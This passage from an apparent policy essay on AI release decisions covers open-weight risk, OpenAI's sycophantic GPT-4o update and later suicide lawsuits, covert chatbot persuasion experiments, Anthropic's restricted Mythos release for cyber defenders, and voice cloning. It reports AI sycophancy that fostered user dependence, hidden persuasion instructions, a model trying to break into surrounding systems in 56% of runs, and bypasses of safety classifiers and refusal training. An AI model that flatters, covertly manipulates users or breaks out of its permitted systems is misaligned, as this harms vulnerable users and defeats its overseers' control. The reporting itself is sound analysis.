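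Price matters too, especially for crimes that depend on volume. A substitute that arrives late and performs slightly worse can still add a lot of harm if it is cheap enough to use at a very large scale. At advertised prices, a full-length run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

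### What release reviews leave out

Marginal risk depends on more than a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.ai, report that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools. For example, a company may find that its model can answer 80% of a set of questions about fraud, but not check how many a beginner could answer with a search engine or last year's open model.

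A review of an open-weight model also has to test what the model could do after tampering. A safety-trained model may refuse to write a phishing email, but users can remove that training, sometimes with a handful of examples, and share the altered copy with people who lack the skill to do it themselves. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers tamper with their own models in this way before release and measure the result.

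Tse and colleagues would also set the level of scrutiny by comparing a model with the closed frontier. A model that exceeds it would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, and one well below it would get a simplified evaluation. This saves effort on harmless models, but it brings back the problem of the moving baseline. As the frontier advances, a model with the same hacking ability would get a lighter review each year, even if the hospitals and small firms it could be used against had not improved their defences. They partly correct for this by asking developers to check periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release.

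Zhang also points out that reviews often don't specify the attacker. When one company reports that a model gives no significant help, it may mean help to trained specialists, while another may mean help to beginners, so readers can't compare their findings. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Testers would commit to an attacker profile before they begin, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial.

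Zhang had weapons and cyberattacks in mind, but the need is just as clear for fraud. The phishing model above might double the takings of a gang with poor English and do nothing for a fluent con artist with a call centre. Even a precise profile doesn't show how many such gangs exist, how much they would steal or how quickly banks would respond. For everyday harms, that information has to come from police, banks and insurers.

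### The American case for monitoring

The most influential official use of marginal risk came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce. In July 2024 it published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report President Biden had ordered in 2023. The report compared open models with closed ones and with other technologies, because the NTIA believed the government shouldn't restrict open models more tightly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

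The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. It therefore recommended that the government collect evidence about risks, judge it against indicators set in advance, and stay ready to act, if necessary by restricting access to some models. It also rejected the crudest use of the moving baseline, pointing out that the existence of other unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to publish one more.

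This approach puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a release, which is reasonable when mistakes are easy to correct. Mistakes with open weights are hard to correct, so evidence of harm can affect only the next release. Monitoring can still help because open models lag behind closed ones. A government that tests the best closed models can see several months ahead what open models are likely to do, but to benefit it would have to decide within those months whether to restrict them. Zhang observes that governments have recognised restricting the release of frontier weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

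## Whether a release can be undone

A company that underestimates how much harm a release will add may still be able to recall the model so that no outsider can use it. It can also stop further harm without a recall. Neither step repairs the harm people have already suffered, which often cannot be repaired.

A developer can recall a hosted model within hours, because users reach it only through the developer's servers. It can often fix a problem without recalling the model, by adding a filter, changing the model's standing instructions, or restricting a single feature, as Google did with Gemini's images of people and xAI did with Grok's image tool.

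These remedies don't work for open weights. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, concluded that developers cannot take back a fully open model (reported in Nihill, *Open access to AI foundational models poses various security and compliance risks*). The developer can publish a safer version, but anyone can keep using the dangerous one. Stopping the harm then depends on banks, spam filters and the police.

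Whether anyone can repair the harm a model causes depends on the kind of harm, and hardly at all on how the company released the model. A bank can refund stolen savings, but nobody can make a leaked medical history secret again or bring back someone who died by suicide, even if the company withdraws the model an hour later.

### The case for releasing and correcting

Some harms appear only when very large numbers of people use a model. A company that hosts the model can watch for these harms and correct them, whereas holding it back would delay the benefits without revealing the problem. OpenAI reasons this way about manipulation, and considers many of the risks from manipulation "best addressed" by measures like monitoring after release rather than testing beforehand.

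The claim about large numbers is correct for rare harms. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one in a million users each week. A one-week trial with 10,000 people would have about a 1% chance of including a victim. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and at that scale the hypothetical chatbot would harm 500 people a week.

The rest of the argument depends on how quickly the company corrects the fault. The chatbot would harm about 360 people if the correction took five days and about 11,000 if it took five months. The company therefore has to notice the harm quickly and be willing to act, even if the harmful version is popular. It could also release the model to 5 million people first, which would harm about five people a week instead of 500, though five cases are easy to overlook.

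### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known reversal was of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update, which the company began rolling out on 24 April 2025, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, the company scores them using several reward signals, and training adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

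The update did well in automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users who tried the new version with those of other users. No test required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health.

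Some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model "felt" slightly off. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries reprinted in the Khaleej Times, cites employees who said that users of this version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too inclined to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

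The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours, and the episode lasted about five days in all.

That recall was fast, but the fault was unusually easy to see because users were soon posting screenshots of absurd flattery. The fault was also foreseeable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, had a section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI could have used that section to write a test that revealed the harm before mass use.

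Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. This promise commits the company to withholding a model over an everyday harm, which its Preparedness Framework doesn't do. But OpenAI didn't say how bad a problem would have to be to block a launch.

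### Harms that monitoring can miss

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is harder to notice than flattery because it develops slowly and the users affected may be happy with the product. In March 2025, a month before the update, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received many emails from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these people felt it understood them as no person ever had. A monitoring system based on complaints would have classed them as satisfied.

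The reporters later identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. The reporters could count only the cases they found, so these figures don't give a rate, and some of these people might have had a crisis without ChatGPT. After interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, the Times concluded that the company had not seen the scale of the disturbing conversations, as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

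One of the three who died was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who took his own life on 11 April 2025, almost two weeks before the sycophantic update. The rollback therefore returned users to an earlier version of the model that his parents blame for his death. They sued OpenAI that August, alleging that its systems detected how serious his conversations had become but didn't end them, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

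On either account, the software responded to signs of danger many times. The dispute is largely over what OpenAI should have done next. Lawsuits over a shooting, as described by the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson PC (2026), raise the same issue. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI did nothing when the shooter opened a second account and continued the same conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't alert the police, and Altman apologised publicly.

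Other conversations may be harder to flag. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father suing over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias, told KQED in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that ChatGPT had led the boy to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. In three sessions alone, the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times. If Habib is right about the cause, a filter for talk of self-harm could have missed much of the danger.

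A San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 such lawsuits in January 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026), and by December there were 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses their complaints, which cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company fostered dependency to keep people using its product. If the plaintiffs win, damages would give companies a financial reason to correct such faults sooner, but a court can offer a bereaved family only money.

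### Withdrawing a model that people love

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. It reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some users wanted more time to move their work to a new model, and others preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models now had the personality improvements users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The company kept the model available to software developers at the time. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes attached users who had already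 begun building their own replacements. So removing even a hosted model from the main product may not end the relationship that the company is worried about.

Many of those customers had good uses for the model, and abruptly taking away something a person depends on can itself do harm, so it would be unfair to attribute the August reversal to greed alone. But a company that fears users will become dependent on a model has a reason to withdraw it early. Few people will be attached to a new version after five days, whereas withdrawing it after a year is likely to lose the company more revenue and cause users more distress. The company can reduce both by giving notice.

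Meta had a much easier decision with Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and meant to help researchers summarise and write them. The company put a free demo online on 15 November 2022 and took it down two days later, after scientists showed that it produced fluent nonsense and invented references. Meta had no subscribers to lose, and experts could recognise the errors at a glance. But removing the demo only took away the most convenient way to use Galactica. Meta had also published the model's weights, which remained available to researchers, so anyone determined to mass-produce fake papers could still have done so.

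### How persuasive chatbots are in practice

Two experiments from 2026 help test OpenAI's view that monitoring suits manipulation better than checks before release. In the first, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Talking with the AI moved opinion about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did.

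| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed its lead but didn't eliminate it. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This is probably because the AI could fit in more factual claims when it wrote faster. Without the limits, it made about 37 per conversation. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could rarely tell them apart.

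The AI also changed how much people donated. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's persuasive effect on participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In that sense, the harm from a misleading chatbot partly fades on its own, but people may vote or give money away before it does.

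*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) simulated a company secretly trying to influence its own users. The eight-week experiment involved 3,160 American voters who had already used the researchers' general-purpose chatbot for four weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

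Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the question, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by 1, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

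The main obstacle was that few conversations carried the message. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. This was despite the researchers adding economic news and suggested topics after the first five weeks to create more openings. Those who encountered it saw only a brief mention, and people with more such conversations were no more persuaded. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

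Velez and colleagues kept their instructions subtle and didn't retrain the model, so a determined company might make it more persuasive. They also point out that a small effect could decide a close election. Still, their results fit the wider picture in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), which found no evidence that the persuasive power measured in studies was having a comparable effect outside them.

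These results are less reassuring about emotional dependence. The hidden campaign was weak partly because the subject seldom came up, whereas people who become attached to a chatbot seek out long conversations about what troubles them. The commercial incentives also differ. Users liked the chatbot less when it argued with them, so covert political persuasion would hurt a company's business, but users came back more often to the version of GPT-4o that validated whatever they said.

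### What to check before release

Developers can test how persuasive a model is before they release it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found that some were clearly more persuasive than others. As OpenAI points out, such a test can't show how often a model will persuade anyone in practice, and Velez and colleagues recommend that future evaluations measure that too. But a developer could use the result to decide how closely to monitor a model, or whether to limit the length and speed of its messages in political conversations.

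A score for persuasiveness also doesn't distinguish good arguments from deception. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A release test should therefore count false claims as well as changes of opinion, especially since participants in the British experiments could seldom spot the false claims.

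Monitoring is well suited to catching influence operations that outsiders run through a company's servers, because the company can look for suspicious accounts and close them. It offers little protection if the company itself is doing the manipulating. For that case, Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits, in which outsiders regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers have become more political. Developers could similarly compare the old and new versions of a model before each update, and include questions designed to elicit flattery.

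Testing for dependence takes a longer trial. A developer could randomly give several thousand volunteers either the old or the new version for eight weeks, then compare how much they used it, how lonely they felt and how they reacted when they lost access. This would miss a one-in-a-million tragedy, but it could detect a common drift towards dependence that would count as a success in a short A/B test. Eight weeks is a long delay for a routine update to a hosted model, but the company could release the update to a small share of users while the trial continued. A developer releasing open weights would have to finish the trial first.

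## Cyberattacks and early access for defenders

A model that finds a flaw in a web browser can help the browser's maker repair it or help a criminal exploit it, so whether the model does more harm than good depends a lot on who gets it first. In a defender-first release, the people who repair software get the model before the general public does. The security industry has long handled single flaws in a similar way. Researchers who find one normally tell the software's maker and wait about 90 days before publishing it, which gives the maker time to write a patch (a correction to the code) and users time to install it.

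In April 2026 Anthropic applied this idea to a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview. This is the strongest recent case of a company withholding its best model because of a non-existential harm.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's announcement *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) explained why the company didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, nearly all of them without human guidance. Every major operating system and web browser had at least one, and one flaw, in an operating system known for tight security, was 27 years old. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, perhaps including some who would be less careful, and warned of severe damage to economies, public safety and national security. The harms it described ranged from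 attacks on single hospitals and schools to attacks on energy and transport systems, and its argument did not involve human extinction.

Anthropic gave early access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

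### How large the threat was

The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on the 32-step simulated attack that the institute later used to measure open models. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It also solved 73% of expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulated network, but a newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts in May, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

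Nobody defended either network, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the Institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once given access to the network. Many clinics, schools and small firms have such systems.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, separated two skills that Anthropic had announced together: finding flaws and turning a known flaw into a working attack. For the second skill, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into an index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Sceptics who had thought the two models equal were relying on tests of a weaker early version of Mythos Preview or on benchmarks where both models scored close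 to the maximum.

Epoch couldn't tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's free credits also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. When Mythos Preview examined curl, one of the most heavily checked code libraries, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Users elsewhere reported fewer false alarms than usual, which saves time.

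Epoch's distinction strengthens the case for keeping the model from the general public. The skill that had improved most would have helped attackers most, while defenders without access could still find many flaws using older models. Anthropic's partners therefore probably had a smaller advantage over other defenders than the number of flaws they found suggests.

### What the early users repaired

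The most detailed account comes from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla's engineers rated 180 of the 271 flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Ordinary browsing can trigger a high-severity flaw, but an attacker usually needs several to take control, because Firefox has layers of protection. In the logs, Mythos Preview repeatedly tried to get through one of those layers but failed because of a design change Mozilla had made earlier.

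The engineers credited their own work as well as the model. They had built a system that tests each suspected flaw, removes duplicates and passes the rest to the right programmer, and more than 100 people contributed code to the repairs. A single volunteer using the same model in their spare time would have fixed far fewer flaws.

Mozilla argues that defenders will eventually win because a program has a finite number of flaws. An attacker needs only one, so defenders have always been at a disadvantage, but cheap searching could let them find and remove nearly all of them. If Mozilla is right, early access can have benefits that outlast the head start. But that applies only to flaws that someone actually repairs, and outside companies like Mozilla the repairs went slowly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported these figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source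 projects:

| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people so far | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic pointed out that most of the 90-day period remained and that it had probably missed some patches. It also admitted that it was adding work for an overworked community. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

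Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck found that maintainers had still fixed only 202 of the 26,153 flaws Anthropic claimed to have discovered, and that only about one in ten had reached a maintainer. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the 202 evidently excludes flaws that partners fixed in their own software (Mozilla alone fixed more than that), and the 26,153 probably includes many minor or unchecked findings. But it suggests that the model found flaws much faster than volunteers could deal with them.

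Businesses patched their own code faster, even with a weaker model. Customers of Anthropic's security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. For many organisations, staff to write and check patches may matter more than getting the best model a few months early.

### A model of the race

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model how long the head start should last as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The game has 48 rounds of one week each.

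The laboratory moves first and chooses a window, *W*, the number of weeks during which only the defender has the new AI model. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The laboratory can also keep the model from both sides for the whole game.

The defender and attacker then race over each flaw. The defender has to find it, then write, test and ship a patch. The attacker only has to find the flaw and prepare an attack, and may also learn about the flaw from the patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and its AI model sets the chance of success. If that chance is *p*, the step takes 1/*p* weeks on average.

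Landolt and colleagues estimate that someone using Mythos Preview has a 31% chance each week of finding a given flaw, 31% of writing a patch, 37% of testing it successfully and 26% of preparing an attack. If both sides have the model, the attacker needs about 7 weeks on average (1/0.31 + 1/0.26) and the defender about 10 (1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37, plus a week to ship). If the attacker has only Claude Opus 4.6, the weekly chances fall to 22% for finding the flaw and 14% for preparing an attack, and the attacker's average time rises to about 12 weeks. The defender then usually ships the patch before the attack is ready.

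Shipping a patch doesn't end the damage, because users take time to install it. For each week in which the attacker exploits a flaw:

*damage = d × (1 − c)*

Here *d* is the weekly damage when nobody has the patch, and *c* is the share of systems that have installed it. The researchers set *d* at 1 and assume that *c* rises by 11 percentage points a week, based on an industry average of 63 days to fix known flaws. An attack three weeks after the patch therefore does about two-thirds of the full damage, and one after nine weeks does almost none.

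The researchers work backwards from the last week to find each side's best strategy for every possible window. They then subtract 0.05 from the defender's welfare for each week of delay, and the laboratory picks the window with the highest result. With two flaws, the results for Mythos Preview were:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attack frequency |
|---|---|
| Both sides from the start | 0.34 |
| The defender only, with the attacker one generation behind | 0.26 |
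| The defender only for 24 weeks, then both | 0.27 |

The best early-access window was 24 weeks. Compared with public release, it improved the defender's welfare by 3.48, about equal to the damage from three and a half weeks of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw. The delay caused a loss of 1.2. With only one flaw to fix, the best window was 12 weeks.

When both the attacker and the defender moved from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare barely changed. Attackers were ready sooner, but users installed patches no faster than before.

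The finding that some head start helps is more believable than the figure of 24 weeks. The weekly chances of success are estimates, which Landolt and colleagues got by having OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert and judge from benchmark results and developers' reports. When they varied the estimates within the range of the simulated experts' disagreement, early access remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials, depending on which pair of models they compared. But five experts played by one model are likely to share mistakes, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

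The cost of delay is a bigger problem. The researchers had no public data on it, so they tried a range of values, found those for which the best window falls between immediate release and the maximum delay, and chose 0.05 from among them. That choice partly predetermined an intermediate result. A high enough cost would have made immediate release the best choice. The researchers acknowledge that the length of the window depends on this value.

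The game also has a single defender, who stands for everyone who repairs software, whereas only about 50 organisations had Mythos Preview at first. It includes no rival laboratory that might release a similar model halfway through the window. It handles at most three flaws at a time, while real maintainers faced thousands. However, the speed of writing and testing patches affected the game's outcome more than any other ability, which fits the experience with open-source software. A laboratory might therefore prevent more attacks by paying for maintainers than by adding weeks to the window.

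### Opening the model to the public

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. A week later, nine weeks after the original announcement, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

Anthropic released Fable 5 but withheld some of its abilities. Separate AI systems called classifiers check what users ask of the model. If a request concerns hacking, or most topics in biology and chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking restrictions, only to its existing partners. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the classifiers and found none, although the AI Security Institute made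 progress towards one in a short trial.

Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it cut everyone off. Some American organisations had Mythos 5 back by 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for everyone on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic then found that several weaker models already on sale could identify the same flaws. On that evidence, the bypass added almost no risk, and Fable 5's users lost access for almost three weeks.

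Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more innocent requests. It also began drafting a scale for judging such bypasses with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. The criteria are how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

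In October, Anthropic replaced the original partner list with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. By then, the public restriction on hacking had lasted much longer than the nine weeks when the whole model was unavailable.

### OpenAI's and Moonshot's responses

OpenAI faced the same decision in August, when it found that it ["cannot rule out"](#) that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it was convinced that Astra had reached that level, because in expert-led tests the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and its release by several weeks to strengthen the safeguards.

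In tests where people or programs tried to trick models into helping with forbidden hacking tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because an attacker can try many times, OpenAI also uses classifiers, monitors activity across conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It warned that these measures would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

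OpenAI planned to release Astra generally while limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Other defenders would get them later through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic had named its launch partners, but OpenAI declined to identify its testers, according to Fortune (2026). That makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether early access is going to the people who maintain the most important software.

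Vetting users also can't stop a model from attacking systems on its own initiative, which was the problem in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI based a test on that incident, giving models very hard tasks and a tempting opportunity to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of runs, while Astra tried in none.

Moonshot had fewer options with Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it intended to publish the weights and could not vet users afterwards. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data instead. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. General programming skill probably accounts for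 much of the rest, and Moonshot couldn't remove that without ruining the product.

Filtering is harder to undo than training a model to refuse. Users can remove refusals fairly easily, but to restore missing knowledge they have to find suitable material and train the model on it. But defenders lose the same knowledge, so filtering gives them no head start. The AI Security Institute's finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 also suggests that the filtering left most of the danger in place.

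Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 30 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Defenders therefore had at most about that long before anyone could download a model of that class without restrictions. This is somewhat longer than the best window in the game by Landolt and colleagues, but only a small share of defenders had access the whole time.

### Who is left out, and who gains

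IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* described Glasswing as limiting Mythos to "a few major technology companies". Anthropic accepts that this isn't enough. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The programme had about 200 members after the June expansion, at most 0.1% of that number.

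Anthropic argues in its defence that its partners maintain software that everyone else uses. It estimates that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people. A small hospital can benefit from a safer version of Windows or Firefox without having Mythos, but only if someone installs the updates. Attackers can study a published patch to find weaknesses in systems that haven't been updated. The hospital may also run specialised software from a supplier without early access. Early access for large companies could therefore leave such organisations with more urgent updates to install and little extra help.

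Other critics doubt Anthropic's motives. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic asked the public to trust figures it wouldn't explain. Epoch's review partly supports the point about finding flaws, but it also found a real jump in the ability to exploit them, which was the more dangerous skill. Anthropic had to keep some details secret, since publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers, but it could have let independent auditors check the totals.

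A restriction can be good publicity and still prevent attacks. OpenAI also had mixed motives for withholding GPT-2. Attacks that didn't happen are hard to count, though. By May some security specialists thought the public reaction was overblown, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). But a month with few attacks while only vetted users had the model could also mean that the restriction worked.

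A shortage of computing power could also explain the limited launch. Mythos Preview cost $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), compared with $50 for Fable 5. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it openly rationed use by subscribers until it had more capacity, so it may have been unable to serve Mythos Preview to everyone in April. But a shortage doesn't explain why the company later blocked hacking requests in particular, or why it offered partners up to $100 million of free use.

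Anthropic set no measurable condition for ending the restriction, which makes these explanations harder for outsiders to judge. In April it said only that it needed safeguards able to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built good enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Seven days later it released Fable 5 with safeguards it called robust enough for general use. It had doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch, so the work may have been almost finished by 2 June. Without a published standard, nobody outside the company could tell whether the safeguards had improved that week or Anthropic had decided to accept more risk.

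## Fraud, impersonation and sexual deepfakes

A criminal who clones a voice exploits someone's trust rather than a flaw in software, so giving defenders early access would help little. Companies have mostly responded by withholding the ability to imitate a particular person and releasing the rest of the model. OpenAI did this with voices from the start, while xAI did it with photographs only after users of its chatbot Grok had made millions of sexualised images.

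### Withheld voice models

Voice Engine, which OpenAI first developed in late 2022, needs only a 15-second recording to produce new speech that closely resembles the speaker. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI announced that it would preview the model but not release it widely because people could misuse it, a risk it considered especially serious in an election year. Before any broad release, OpenAI wanted a way to verify that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to copy. It also urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.

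A few vetted partners were already using the model for work that a complete ban would have prevented. Doctors used audio from a young patient's school video to restore her voice after a brain tumour took away her fluent speech. Other partners translated videos while keeping the speaker's voice, or gave people who cannot speak a less robotic voice.

OpenAI withheld only Voice Engine's voice-cloning feature from ordinary users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the same model had powered ChatGPT's spoken replies since September 2023, with voices based on recordings by professional actors.

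The restriction is now looser but still in place. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access in December 2025, but only for "eligible customers". As of October 2026, OpenAI also required the speaker to record a fixed sentence of consent, and rejected samples whose voice did not match that recording. This safeguard is sensible, but the patient with the brain tumour might have been unable to read the sentence aloud.

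Microsoft has kept a comparable system, VALL-E 2, as a research project. In tests on two collections of recordings, its speech scored better than the real recordings for accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. Some demonstrations used only three seconds of audio. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* says the company has no plans to turn the model into a product or give the public access, and warns that people could use it to fool voice identification or impersonate someone.

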